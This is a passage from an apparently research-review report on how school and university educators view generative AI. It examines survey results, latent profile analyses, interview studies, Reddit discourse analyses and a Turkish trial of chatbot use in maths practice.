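Some of the differences need another explanation. Concern about AI's environmental effects varied by 31 points between fields, although those effects don't depend on whether a field sets essays or exams. Faculty who dislike AI for one reason may become more willing to believe other criticisms of it, or the humanities may attract people who care more about the environment. At UBC, the highest rate of non-use for teaching, 78 per cent, was in design, architecture and the creative and performing arts, where much of the work students submit is not writing. However, that figure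 comes from only about 20 people.

Engineering faculty are also hard to class as welcoming or resisting AI. Half of those in the College Board survey were positive about AI in higher education, but 48 per cent of those in Watson and Rainie's survey feared for their students' careers, close to the average for all fields. An engineer can find AI an excellent teaching aid and still worry that it will replace junior engineers.

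The explanation also does not account for the gap between types of college. Faculty at open-enrolment and highly selective colleges reported almost the same amount of trouble with students' AI use, but differed more over AI's benefits. For example, 41 per cent at open-enrolment colleges agreed that AI helps students develop research skills, compared with 29 per cent at the most selective.

### The technology acceptance model

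Many studies of teachers and AI start from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people take up new software. In this model, people's judgements of how useful a tool would be to them and how easy it is to use shape their intention to use it, and that intention predicts whether they do. For example, a chemistry teacher who thinks a chatbot writes good quiz questions and is simple to operate would be expected to form an intention to use it and then use it.

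Teachers who intend to use AI do not reliably do so. *Profiles of Primary School Teachers' Engagement with Generative AI* (Fuchs and Lenzgeiger, 2026) reports a survey of 295 primary teachers in Bavaria during the 2023/24 school year. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average intended use of AI for preparing lessons was 2.57, but their actual use was 1.37, close to the minimum. Fuchs and Lenzgeiger suggest that strict data-protection rules and the lack of compulsory AI training may partly explain the teachers' caution. Similarly, teachers with favourable attitudes to earlier classroom technology still lacked the time, equipment or confidence to use it.

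The model also treats teachers as choosing alone. *The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress on Chinese teachers' continuance* (2026) adds pressure from people in authority, professional norms and the example of colleagues. In its interviews, teachers often said they had learned about AI from peers, and one said the school promoted new technology, which encouraged people to experiment. A teacher in such a school might use AI every week without having a high opinion of it.

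Third, the model omits objections of principle. Someone can find a chatbot useful and easy to use but still decline to use it because of how its makers obtained their training data. The model would predict that this person adopts the chatbot, which would be wrong for many who signed the open letters.

### How much attitudes explain at one British university

Yang, Öge and colleagues, mostly at the University of Warwick, tried to measure some of these wider influences in *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (2026). In June and July 2025, they surveyed 272 volunteers at one university in the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive British universities. The sample had 148 academics and 124 professional services staff, who work in areas such as governance, compliance and student services. Only 72 participants worked in science,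 technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

Respondents rated their overall view of generative AI in education from 1 to 5 and picked the three main obstacles to using it from a list of eleven. Yang and colleagues had sorted the obstacles into four kinds: individual (such as lack of time), institutional (such as lack of approved tools), ethical (such as worries about academic integrity) and cultural (such as a preference for traditional teaching). They analysed the answers with multinomial logistic regression, which estimates how belonging to a group changes the odds of choosing one kind of obstacle over another. They also used structural equation modelling, which fits several regressions together, so the model can include both the effect of a respondent's subject on attitude and the effect of attitude on the choice of obstacles.

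STEM staff were 0.58 points more favourable to AI than other staff on the five-point scale. Academics were about half a point less favourable than professional services staff, perhaps because academics grade the essays. Non-STEM staff had less than half the odds that STEM staff had of naming an individual or an institutional obstacle rather than a cultural one. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they chose ethical obstacles over cultural ones, although ethical worries were most common among non-STEM academics.

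People's subject and role explained little about which obstacles they chose. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, subject scored 0.012 and role 0.041. Even the small effect of subject is uncertain, because the regression counted each of a person's choices as a separate observation, which makes the sample seem larger than 272 people and chance differences seem more reliable than they are.

Yang and colleagues do not report what share of the variation attitudes explain, but they do report that each extra point of favourability was associated with fewer ethical obstacles (a coefficient of −0.18) and more institutional ones (+0.19). The two coefficients almost cancel, as one would expect if everyone had to name three obstacles. An enthusiast who saw no ethical problem might then name licences and approvals to complete the list. The result is therefore weak evidence that enthusiasts face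 more institutional obstacles.

Staff who thought the university gave clear guidance or enough training resources were not reliably more favourable to AI than those who didn't, contrary to a common hope among university managers. When staff described obstacles in their own words, the largest group of comments (21) were outright rejections of AI in teaching. The next largest (20) were complaints that the university allowed only Microsoft's Copilot.

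### How latent profile analysis forms groups

Some researchers sort teachers into types, usually with latent profile analysis, instead of asking how much a teacher's subject or use of AI matters.

Mah, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *School teachers in Germany and Denmark*, had 532 teachers rate eight statements about AI tools in school, such as that the tools distract students from learning, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree).

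They then assume that the sample is a mixture of a fixed number of hidden groups, each with its own size and typical answers. The standard model also assumes that, within a group, knowing a teacher's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another.

The software starts with an estimate of the groups, calculates each teacher's probability of belonging to each one, uses those probabilities to improve the estimate, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. Suppose that on a five-point question a sceptical group with 60 per cent of teachers averages 2, a favourable group with 40 per cent averages 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A teacher who answers 4 has an 83 per cent chance of belonging to the favourable group. For a teacher who answers 3, which is equally far from both averages, the chance depends only on the groups' sizes and is 40 per cent.

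Finally, the researchers run the analysis with two groups, three, four and so on, and decide how many to keep. More groups fit the answers better, so they use criteria that charge for complexity. Two common ones are

AIC = 2*p* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *L* is the likelihood of the answers under the model, *p* the number of quantities the software has to estimate and *n* the number of teachers. Lower is better. With 532 teachers, BIC charges about 6.3 for each extra quantity and AIC only 2.

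Mah and colleagues used latent class analysis, which groups people by their answers to categorical questions. Going from four groups to five added 25 parameters and reduced −2 ln *L* by 92.5. The penalty for the added parameters was 50 under AIC, which was therefore lower with five groups, and 157 under BIC, which was lower with four. They followed BIC, as most researchers do. AIC was still falling at eight groups, the most they tried, and a third criterion, the adjusted BIC, was lowest at seven. The finding that German and Danish teachers fall into four types therefore depends partly on the choice of criterion.

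### The groups that studies report

*A profile analysis of pre-service teachers' AI acceptance* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 453 Chinese trainee teachers into Cautious Supporters (54 per cent), High Acceptors (19 per cent), Skeptics (17 per cent) and Pragmatic Adopters (10 per cent). All four groups were concerned about the technology itself. *Latent Profiles of Turkish Pre-Service Teachers' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Demirdiş, 2026) found three profiles among 529 trainees, most of whom were moderately open to AI. Trainees' stage in the programme predicted their profile, but their gender and type of programme did not.

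Mah and colleagues labelled 52 per cent of the German and Danish teachers they studied "ambiguous" and 39 per cent "(rather) optimistic". Another 5 per cent fell into a critical group, and 3 per cent into a "critically reflective" group that saw both large benefits and serious risks.

Fuchs and Lenzgeiger used k-means clustering, a simpler method that puts teachers in the group whose average answers are closest to their own. They asked teachers whether AI in school brings more risks than opportunities, whether they trust it and whether they want training. The largest group, Interested but Uncertain, had 45 per cent of the teachers. Trusting Learners made up 30 per cent and Skeptical Rejecters 25 per cent.

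Most of these studies find a large group between enthusiasm and rejection. If teachers were polarised, the analyses should have produced two large groups with extreme answers. The teachers in Germany and Denmark labelled "ambiguous" were in fact mild sceptics. On average, they mildly disagreed that AI raises students' interest or improves their problem-solving, and mildly agreed that it distracts students and makes deep understanding harder. The optimists mostly held equally mild views in the other direction. Together these two groups made up more than nine-tenths of the sample.

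The samples limit how widely these findings apply. Trainees have little classroom experience of how AI affects homework, and the Bavarian answers date from the first full school year after ChatGPT's release. None of these studies covers university faculty or American school teachers.

### Whether the groups are real

Groups like these can appear even when opinion varies smoothly. If teachers differed only in their general liking for AI, and that liking followed a bell curve, those who liked AI more would tend to give more favourable answers to all eight questions, so the answers would be correlated. The model treats answers within a group as uncorrelated, so a single group cannot reproduce this pattern. The software therefore divides teachers into groups, such as low, middle and high, until little correlation remains within each. The middle group will usually be the largest, because most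 teachers are near the middle of the curve. The results would look much like the published profiles even though teachers did not fall into distinct types.

The way people move between groups shows how artificial the boundaries can be. Mah and colleagues analysed the German and Danish teachers together and then each country separately. These were the same 532 people giving the same answers, but the groups changed:

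| Group | Teachers when analysed together | Teachers when analysed by country |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 278 | 284 |
| (Rather) optimistic | 209 | 160 |
| (Rather) critical | 28 | 74 |
| Critically reflective | 17 | 14 |

The number of critics more than doubled, and the number of optimists fell by about 50. Either 5 or 14 per cent is a defensible estimate of the share of these teachers who are critical of AI.

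The evidence for the Bavarian groups is weaker still. Fuchs and Lenzgeiger report the average silhouette width, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next one. It is near 1 for cleanly separated groups and near 0 when people sit on the borders. Dividing people into two groups scored 0.353, four groups 0.321 and three groups 0.297, but they chose three because that solution was the easiest to interpret. When they compared these three groups with those from a second clustering method, the agreement was 0.26 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

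Some evidence suggests that the groups differ in more than how much they like AI. If that were the only difference, interest in training should rise steadily from the most sceptical group to the most trusting. In Bavaria it peaked in the middle, with the uncertain group averaging 4.92 out of 6, the trusting group 4.20 and the sceptics 2.58. Amzalag, Kurtz and colleagues, in *Beyond Adoption or Resistance*, found a similar complication among 501 Israeli teachers surveyed in early 2025, whom they grouped as Closed and Skeptical, Open but Anxious, and Open and Confident. Among teachers with similar levels of anxiety about AI, some used it very little and others extensively, depending on how much teaching value they saw in it. The studies cannot establish exactly how many types of teacher there are.

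Researchers could test this further by fitting a model with one or two continuous scales to the same answers and comparing it with the group model. If both models fit the answers equally well, the named types would be a convenient summary of differences of degree.

### Does using AI change teachers' minds?

Non-users dislike AI more than users do. Trying AI may win people over, people who already like it may be the ones who try it, or something else, such as the subject a person teaches, may encourage both liking AI and using it.

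Differences between subjects explain only a small part of the gap in opinion between faculty who use AI and those who don't. Business faculty both use AI more and like it more than English faculty, which would produce a gap even if use had no effect on opinion. But if users and non-users within each field had held identical opinions, non-users would have been only about 3 percentage points more negative overall. The actual gap in the College Board survey is 31 points.

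Angehr and colleagues say they cannot tell how much use shapes attitudes and how much attitudes shape use. Their definition of use also makes the results harder to interpret, because it includes plagiarism detection, which a third of respondents had used AI for. An English professor who has only used an AI detector therefore counts as a user. This may help explain why English and mathematics faculty have similar rates of use (73 and 74 per cent) but very different opinions of AI.

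Comparisons between countries and over time don't show that approval of AI consistently rises with familiarity. Danish schools have been more digital than German ones for decades, yet in the study by Mah and colleagues, German teachers saw more benefit in AI for individualised learning and felt more capable of teaching with it than Danish teachers did. At Harvard, opinion of AI's effect on courses worsened between 2025 and 2026, when faculty were seeing more of it, mostly through students' use. Writing quizzes with a chatbot may improve a professor's opinion of AI, while reading forty machine-written essays may damage it. Surveys that ask only about the professor's own use miss the second effect.

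Repeated surveys of different people cannot settle the question either. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) reports surveys that put the same core questions to university staff and students in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The results can show whether opinion on campus has shifted, but not whether the people who began using AI are the ones who changed their minds.

Studies that question the same teachers more than once come closer. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026) followed American middle- and high-school teachers through workshops in June and July 2025. The teachers used one AI tool to write a marking rubric for programming tasks and another to generate feedback, and were more willing to adopt such tools afterwards. This suggests that a good first experience can raise willingness, at least for a while. But teachers who give up part of their summer for a workshop on AI are probably open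 to it already, and participants often give organisers favourable answers. Willingness to use a rubric generator is also much narrower than approval of AI for students.

*Shiksha Copilot* (2025) surveyed Indian teachers' trust in educational AI before and after they used an AI tool for planning lessons. Of the 601 teachers who completed the first survey, 406 could be matched across both, so about a third are missing from the comparison. If disappointed teachers were more likely to drop out, the remaining answers would make the tool look better than it was. Other training studies measure something other than trust. *AI Academy* (2025), for example, judged a programme for university instructors by how they rated their own AI literacy, but an instructor can learn much more about AI and like it less.

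An experiment would settle the direction of cause. Researchers could recruit teachers with a range of opinions, randomly give half of them training and tools now and the other half a year later, and survey everyone's attitudes to AI before the start, at the end and some months afterwards. Because the order would be random, a lasting difference between the halves would show that use changes attitudes. To detect a shift of 0.3 of a standard deviation reliably, researchers would need about 175 teachers in each half, fewer in total than several of the surveys here included. They would also have to include sceptics, who are the least likely to volunteer. In Bavaria, the Skeptical Rejecters were the group least interested in training.

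## What educators say in interviews and online

An experiment of that kind could show whether using AI changes teachers' opinions, but it would reveal little about why. To learn the reasons, researchers mostly rely on long interviews with a few dozen people or on surveys with open-ended questions. Such samples cannot show how common an opinion is, but they can help show how someone came to hold it.

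### Permission, pay and a colleague's recommendation

For *Relief or displacement?* (2025), Dangol, Bowers and colleagues interviewed 22 teachers for about an hour each that spring. All worked for one American district of more than 38,000 students, which had encouraged staff to try AI since 2023 and supplied MagicSchool AI, a program that drafts lesson plans and other materials. The district had no formal rules yet for AI in classrooms, so teachers had to set most limits themselves.

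Several teachers had permission to use AI before they had a firm opinion of it. A middle-school science teacher hesitated until the district promoted AI, then carried on because "I won't get in trouble for using it". Another teacher became interested through a training course that counted towards a pay rise. Others took up AI after a friend did. One science and technology teacher heard about it from a social studies colleague, tried the district's program over the summer, was soon "all in", and later ran a training session for the whole school.

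Official training on its own may matter less. Anders and Akopyan (2026), in *Faculty Experience with Generative AI Integration into the Teaching and Learning Process*, interviewed five instructors in a university English programme in Armenia in spring 2024. All five knew the university ran sessions on teaching with AI, but none had attended. One felt they knew too little to benefit, and another admitted to some "arrogance". Several wanted encouragement from someone they trusted.

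Educators who attend training seem to grow more confident. Alkhasawneh, Hernández-Leo and colleagues collected reflections from 134 Spanish school teachers and professors at five points between April 2023 and April 2025, before they took a training course. The early reflections combined curiosity with ethical worries, and the later ones were more confident about how to teach with AI. As in other training studies, though, the participants may have favoured AI from the start, and the study ended before the year when Harvard professors' opinion of AI fell sharply.

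Official pressure to adopt AI can also cause resentment. In an earlier survey by the AAUP, the American professors' association, 71 per cent of respondents said that administrators made decisions about AI with little or no input from faculty, staff or students, according to Insight Into Academia's *AAUP Report Urges Faculty Oversight in AI Adoption Across Higher Education*. Many of these professors saw official backing for AI as an imposition, whereas school teachers in the district that Dangol and colleagues studied saw it as protection. Professors usually choose their own teaching materials, so they have more control to lose. The AAUP exists partly to defend that control, and the people who answer its surveys probably mind losing it more than most.

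### Workload and lost teaching assistants

The AAUP's latest report, published on December 2, 2026, draws on written answers that more than 200 part-time and full-time faculty gave in April. The report acknowledges that its sample does not represent all the association's members. Several respondents who use AI reluctantly said they had turned to it to replace teaching assistants, graders and office staff whom their campuses no longer provide.

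Whitford's article on the report quotes a part-time social scientist who uses Claude as a "teaching assistant" because the campus has no human ones. A law professor who doesn't use AI finds the growing volume of work "unmanageable". Another respondent said librarians had been told to make up for missing staff with AI, on the understanding that the posts would never be filled. Britt Paris, who chairs the committee behind the report, calls AI a "tool of austerity".

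Before it collected the answers, the AAUP had already warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) that AI threatened academic jobs through "work intensification and job losses". That view may have influenced who replied and which answers the committee chose to highlight. Still, whether a campus has teaching assistants does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

Educators differ on what counts as routine work. A tenure-track scientist told the AAUP, "I handle the teaching, and AI handles the administration", but this professor uses AI for tasks including grading papers and writing study guides, which many colleagues would call teaching.

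Teachers' accounts conflict on whether AI reduces their workload. A high-school teacher told Dangol and colleagues that it had cut their stress "like 80 fold". For *STEM Faculty Perspectives on Generative AI in Higher Education*, De Silva, Song and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups in 2025 with 29 science and engineering faculty at San Francisco State University. The participants spent less time writing material and more time checking and correcting what AI wrote, and De Silva and colleagues doubt that this saves any work overall. Both accounts could be right, since an email to parents needs little checking, while an exam question with a wrong answer key causes a lot of trouble. Neither study measured anyone's hours. Some of the checking has also become unnecessary since 2025. One of the school teachers complained of having to describe graphs in words because the AI could not read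 images, which current systems do well.

### Professional identity and innovation resistance theory

A high-school teacher who works with students learning English told Dangol and colleagues that using AI feels a little like cheating: "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?" Some university faculty feel this more strongly. *Opting Out of AI* (2025) surveyed 294 full-time faculty in the humanities and social sciences at two American public universities in 2024. About 99 of them did not use generative AI and explained why. One wrote, "When I put my name on something, it is my own."

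The study interprets these answers with innovation resistance theory, which Ram and Sheth proposed in 1989 to explain why people turn down new products. It assumes that people tend to prefer things as they are, and divides the obstacles to change into functional and psychological barriers. Functional barriers concern the product, which may fit badly into people's habits, offer too little improvement or carry a risk. Psychological barriers concern the user's beliefs, such as loyalty to a tradition or dislike of the product's image. A chemistry teacher who avoids a chatbot because it gets equations wrong faces a functional barrier, which a better model would remove. If the same teacher believes that a proper chemist writes their own problems, the barrier is psychological, and a better model might strengthen it.

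The non-users gave five kinds of reason. The study classifies three as functional barriers: lacking time or knowing too little about AI, seeing nothing to gain from it, and fearing present and future harm. It classifies the other two as psychological barriers: feeling that AI clashes with one's identity as a scholar, and believing that it threatens human creativity and thought.

This scheme covers more than the technology acceptance model, but it still handles moral objections badly. One non-user described the treatment of the low-paid workers who screen disturbing material for ChatGPT as "unethical and horrific". Under the theory, this counts as a functional barrier, although the objection would stand even if ChatGPT worked perfectly. Another non-user objected "on a moral and creative basis" because AI companies take from authors and artists. The theory is meant to explain what keeps people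 from an innovation that is assumed to be worth having, so it doesn't fit people who, like many signers of the open letters, think companies should not have built generative AI this way.

Non-users in *Opting Out of AI* were more worried about AI than users, although the paper reports the opposite. It gives average concern scores of 1.94 for users and 1.77 for non-users and takes the higher score to mean more worry. This seems to be a misreading of the scale. Counting "major concern" as 1 and "not a concern" as 4 reproduces both averages almost exactly from the published answers, so a lower score means more worry. Non-users also chose "major concern" more often on eight of ten items. The widest gap was over originality, which was a major concern for 73 per cent of non-users and 43 per cent of users.

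Crimmins, Sanders O'Leary and Strempel (2026) conclude that faculty resistance to AI reflects "pedagogical care rather than technological reluctance". Their study, *Cognitive offloading, critical pedagogy, and connectivist learning shape academic responses*, draws on interviews in 2025 with 30 faculty from a range of disciplines. Participants were enthusiastic about AI's creative uses but worried about students' dependence on it, and they thought of integrity as preserving one's own judgement. Their peers, institutions and ethical views all influenced whether they adopted AI.

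That is probably true of many people, but not all of them. In *Opting Out of AI*, non-users were less comfortable with technology in general than users (3.66 versus 3.92 out of 5), and the more comfortable non-users were more likely to intend to start using AI. The gap is modest. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-user would be more comfortable with technology than a randomly chosen user about 40% of the time. A person can also feel both reluctance and care, and is likely to mention the care first in an interview.

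### Discovering that students used AI

One of the Armenian instructors set a creative writing task that carried few marks, so that students would feel free to use their imagination. Several students admitted using AI for it, which left the instructor angry, sad and let down. Another instructor came to suspect that AI was writing both the posts and the replies on online discussion boards, and replaced the boards with quizzes in class.

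Faculty in San Francisco noticed that more students were finishing their programming assignments, but that many could not fix the code when it failed because they had never worked out its logic. De Silva and colleagues call this an "illusion of student competency".

In both studies, such experiences seem to have changed how instructors assess students more than whether they approve of AI. San Francisco faculty described returning to pen-and-paper and oral exams, but also setting assignments in which students solve a problem themselves and then criticise a chatbot's solution. The Armenian instructors summed up their views cautiously but mostly favourably, one as "Ambiguously excited maybe." The disappointment was largely with students. For *I'm Not Worried about Robots Taking Over the World*, Seeley and Cournoyea interviewed 37 faculty at the University of Toronto Mississauga about their emotional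 responses to AI. The quotation in the title continues, "I Guess I'm Worried about People".

### Reluctant users and doubtful abstainers

A high-school science teacher in the study by Dangol and colleagues may have been "the most vocally against it" in the school because of AI's harm to the environment, but used it about once a week. A social studies teacher in the same district compared AI to an assistant who could take over the bureaucratic parts of an 80-hour week. This teacher also worried about AI's carbon footprint and used it about once a month.

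Other educators hold back from using AI but have reasons to start. One Armenian instructor had never used AI to give students feedback and felt uncomfortable doing so, but added, "I believe I should do it, actually." The law professor in the AAUP survey abstains and is falling behind. If workloads keep growing, that professor might start using AI without liking it any better.

Many of the school teachers focused more on where to draw a line than on whether to be for or against AI. One middle-school science and social studies teacher allows AI while students practise a skill but forbids it when they must show they have mastered it. A special education teacher who describes their own teaching as "old school" hardly uses AI in lessons, but tells fourth graders they may ask it for help wording an idea as long as the idea is their own.

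*Traditionalist, Progressive and Ambivalent* (James, Pike and colleagues, 2025) divides Australian educators who teach "enabling" programmes, which prepare people for undergraduate study, into the three groups in its title. In *Behind the Scenes*, a conference presentation about the research, James, Valentine and colleagues explain that the team started with three assumed groups. Traditionalists see AI as a threat to academic integrity, Progressives see it as a valuable tool, and the Uncertain are unsure what it will mean. The team set out to test these descriptions. Because the researchers started with three groups, ending with three is weak evidence that educators fall into three types.

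The change of name from the Uncertain to the Ambivalent is more informative, and presumably reflects what the educators told the researchers. An ambivalent person holds two conflicting opinions, rather than having yet to form one. James, Pike and colleagues (2025) also used the title *Reluctant, Ambivalent and Progressive*, and "reluctant" is a better word than "traditionalist" for someone who uses AI but wishes they did not have to.

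### Who does not give interviews

Anders and Akopyan emailed all 19 available instructors in their programme. Seven replied, and two of those wrote that they strongly opposed AI and did not want to take part. The mixture of caution and optimism in the study therefore does not include the views of the firmest opponents.

Other studies may have underrepresented opponents of AI without the researchers noticing. The district's director of educational technology sent out the invitation for Dangol and colleagues' study, and 14 of the 17 participants who said how often they used AI used it at least once a week. In the San Francisco study, 27 of the 29 participants (93 per cent) had used AI in teaching, compared with 77 per cent of faculty in the College Board survey who had used it for any professional purpose. Both studies paid participants $75, which may have attracted some people with no strong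 interest in AI, but a teacher who refuses AI on principle has little reason to spend an hour or more discussing how to integrate it.

Interviewees also explain their choices after making them. A teacher who began using AI because everyone else in the department did may sincerely remember choosing it for the students' sake. Comments about colleagues can help correct for this, as can unflattering admissions, such as the science teacher's relief at not getting into trouble.

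### A quarter of a million Reddit records

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities, where most users write under pseudonyms and some would turn down an interview. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 22 million posts and comments written in 26 education communities between November 2022 and April 2026. They kept the 270,929 that contained "AI" or the name of a tool such as ChatGPT or Turnitin. They then used a language model to remove about 17,700 irrelevant ones, including some from a law-school community, where "LLM" can also mean a Master of Laws.

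Yüce and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation to find the themes, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. If "flagged", "Turnitin" and "score" often appear in the same comments, for example, the software is likely to put them in one topic. A researcher then reads examples and names the topic. The team tried between 5 and 60 topics, settled on 18 that were reasonably coherent and distinct, and dropped one that made no sense. They assigned each record to its main topic and grouped the remaining 17 topics into five clusters. Academic integrity was the largest, with 37 per cent of the records, followed by teaching with 28 per cent, career anxiety with 16 and policy with 13.

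The clusters are more reliable than the individual topics. Two people who checked 583 records by hand agreed on the topic 43 per cent of the time and on the cluster 62 per cent. Many of their disagreements were between neighbouring topics, such as detecting cheating and punishing it.

Yüce and colleagues divide the discussion into three phases. Until August 2023, detecting AI and evading detection made up an unusually large share of it. In the next school year attention moved to enforcement, whose share rose from 8.8 to 12.5 per cent. From July 2024, the combined share of three themes (using AI for everyday tasks, redesigning assessment and choosing tools) was 4.6 percentage points higher than in the first phase, and the share for detection was 4.4 points lower. They describe this as a move "from policing AI to integrating it".

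That is too strong for a shift of this size. Enforcement reached 15.1 per cent in the last quarter of 2024, well into the third phase. "Redesigning assessment" also includes professors' recommendations to return to closed-book exams, which is a way of keeping AI out.

### Why gloomy themes draw more replies

Yüce and colleagues also used a model trained on social media posts to score each record's tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Tone was negative on balance in 13 of the 17 themes, and more negative themes tended to draw more comments per post. The rank correlation between tone and comments was −0.72, where −1 would mean that a more negative theme always drew more comments. Posts that gave gut reactions to AI in the classroom had a median tone of −0.61 and drew 37.5 comments each. Posts comparing AI tools had a median of +0.17 and drew 4.7.

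Differences between communities probably explain part of the pattern, though anger may well attract replies too. Totals published by Yüce and colleagues show that, across all subjects, r/Professors gets about 27 comments per post and r/Teachers about 24. The figure is about 4 in r/edtech, where many posts are advertisements, and about one comment for every two posts in r/gradadmissions, a community for applicants to graduate school. Complaints about cheating are common in the first two communities, while r/edtech has many comparisons of tools. Choosing a degree, another cheerful theme with few comments, makes up 77 per cent of the AI discussion in r/gradadmissions. A better test would compare gloomy and cheerful posts within the same community.

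Tone is also a poor measure of opinion about AI. "My best student lied to me" is negative in tone whether or not the writer allows chatbots. One very negative theme, the fear that AI will replace whole professions, drew only 8 comments per post. Yüce and colleagues think accusations and cheating cases draw more comments because they call for an immediate answer, unlike a distant threat.

### Two smaller Reddit studies

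Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, used a language model to label the claims in 3,789 posts from 2023 and 2024, 2,769 of them from r/Teachers. In that community, 55 per cent of posts claimed or implied that AI harms learning, and 32 per cent that it helps. Gaba and De Cristofaro call this "dual framing" and think that teachers weigh the trade-offs. But only 7.4 per cent of the posts made both claims, compared with the about 18 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. A post that mentioned a benefit was therefore less likely than average to mention a harm.

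DeVito, Vallala and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Generative AI in Education*, studied 1,199 posts and 13,959 direct replies, mostly from 2024. They found 47 per cent to be negative, 38 per cent positive and 15 per cent neutral. This is much more favourable than the result from Yüce and colleagues, who found 64 per cent negative and 29 per cent positive. The search terms may explain much of the difference. DeVito and colleagues searched for phrases such as "AI and personalized learning" and "AI teaching tools", and r/ChatGPT was one of their main sources.

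Teachers' tone in the study's data depended heavily on the topic. They wrote 291 positive and 187 negative posts and comments on personalised learning, but 129 positive and 192 negative on AI's effect on the teaching profession. Across the four topics for which the study gives teachers' figures, the totals are 549 positive and 548 negative. These totals exclude cheating, the largest topic and probably one of the most negative.

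DeVito and colleagues also report that 45 per cent of comments had the same tone as the post they answered, and take this as a sign of real dialogue rather than an echo chamber. But if posts and comments each had the overall mix of tones, about 39 per cent would match by chance. A different tone does not always mean disagreement, since a cheerful reply to a student's complaint may be meant to comfort.

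### Does the argument look more polarised online?

The scoring used earlier for surveys, with −1 for negative, 0 for the middle and 1 for positive, gives a rough comparison:

| Source | What it counts | Negative | Middle | Positive | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Board | Faculty members' overall view | 45% | 22% | 34% | 0.77 |
| Yüce and colleagues | Tone of posts and comments | 64% | 7% | 29% | 0.81 |
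| Gaba and De Cristofaro | Claims about learning in r/Teachers | 60% | 9% | 31% | 0.82 |
| DeVito and colleagues | Tone of posts and comments | 47% | 15% | 38% | 0.84 |

The row for Gaba and De Cristofaro leaves out the one-fifth of posts that made no claim about learning. Its middle column shows posts that claimed both harm and help. The other two Reddit studies include students as well as educators.

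By this measure, Reddit is slightly more polarised than the College Board survey and more than twice as polarised as the University of British Columbia's, whose variance was 0.36 when faculty could answer "both". The Reddit studies also find far fewer views in the middle. Much of this difference probably comes from the format. An interviewee has an hour to qualify a first answer, and a survey can offer a middle option, but a Reddit user who is annoyed about one essay writes about that essay. The studies also count posts rather than people, so a teacher who complains about cheating in one post and recommends a lesson-planning prompt in another appears at both ends. People with mild views may read these threads without posting.

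It is also hard to tell who is posting. Yüce and colleagues had a language model guess from people's posts whether they were faculty or students. Where a choice between the two was possible, two human annotators agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time, but they agreed with the model only 56 and 67 per cent of the time. The users in the study are disproportionately male, North American and English-speaking. Some of the enthusiasm comes from people selling software.

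Much of the conflict on Reddit is between faculty and students. About 17 per cent of the threads in the largest study included both groups, and these threads were longer and stayed active for more time than others. Nearly a third of these mixed threads were about detecting AI or punishing its use. The hostility is between accusers and accused, so it does not show that educators who use AI dislike those who refuse it. *The Role of Emotions and Beliefs*, a study of instructors and students, reports "polarized attitudes" in both groups, but links them to beliefs about whether technology or teaching should come first.

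The interviews contain a few mild signs of ill feeling between educators. A teacher in the study by Dangol and colleagues said that coworkers assume AI users are "just plugging in and using no thought". Another thought that people who avoid AI mostly fail to understand it and fear something like the *Terminator* films. In both cases, one side attributes the other's choice to a personal failing. None of the three studies searched the Reddit data for what educators write about colleagues who disagree with them. Such a search could help show how common these attitudes are.

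## What experiments show about learning and critical thinking

Most educators think AI weakens students' critical thinking. To check such beliefs, researchers give AI to some students but not to similar ones, then test both groups. Their results seem to contradict each other, partly because some researchers let students use AI during the test and others didn't.

### Performance with AI and ability without it

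A student with a chatbot open may solve nine algebra problems out of ten, then only four in a supervised exam without it the next day. The exam score measures what the student can do alone. An employer may care mostly about the first score, since staff can keep the chatbot open. A school sets the problems to teach algebra, so it cares more about the exam score. The refusers' argument that students learn through effort is also about what students can do alone.

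To compare results from tests with different scales, researchers use a standardised effect size:

d = (treatment mean − control mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a class that studied the Treaty of Versailles with a chatbot averages 65 out of 100 on a supervised test, a class that studied without one averages 60, and the standard deviation is 20. The effect size, d, is then 5/20, or 0.25, which researchers often write as 0.25 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the chatbot class did better than about 60 per cent of the other class. With a standard deviation of 10, the same five-point difference would give a d of 0.5, so effect size depends on the spread of scores as well as on how much students learned. Most meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, use Hedges' *g*, which is d corrected for small samples.

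Educational programmes usually have small effects. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 randomised trials in which the median effect was 0.10 standard deviations. In another review, the average gain from structured human tutoring was 0.29 standard deviations.

### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish maths classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025, reports one of the most cited trials. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead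 of answers, and the rest without AI. All of them then took a test on the same topic without help.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Students with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more practice problems than those without AI but did no better or worse on the test. For example, if the students without AI had solved four out of ten practice problems and averaged 60 on the test, the chatbot group would have solved about six and averaged about 50, and the tutor group would have solved about nine and averaged 60.

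In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues suggest that students tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch" and then did worse on their own. They also write that the tutor's safeguards "largely mitigated" the harm. That is fair, but the tutor group's excellent practice scores did not lead to better test scores. A school could cite this trial as a reason to choose a tutoring tool over an ordinary chatbot, but not over a textbook.

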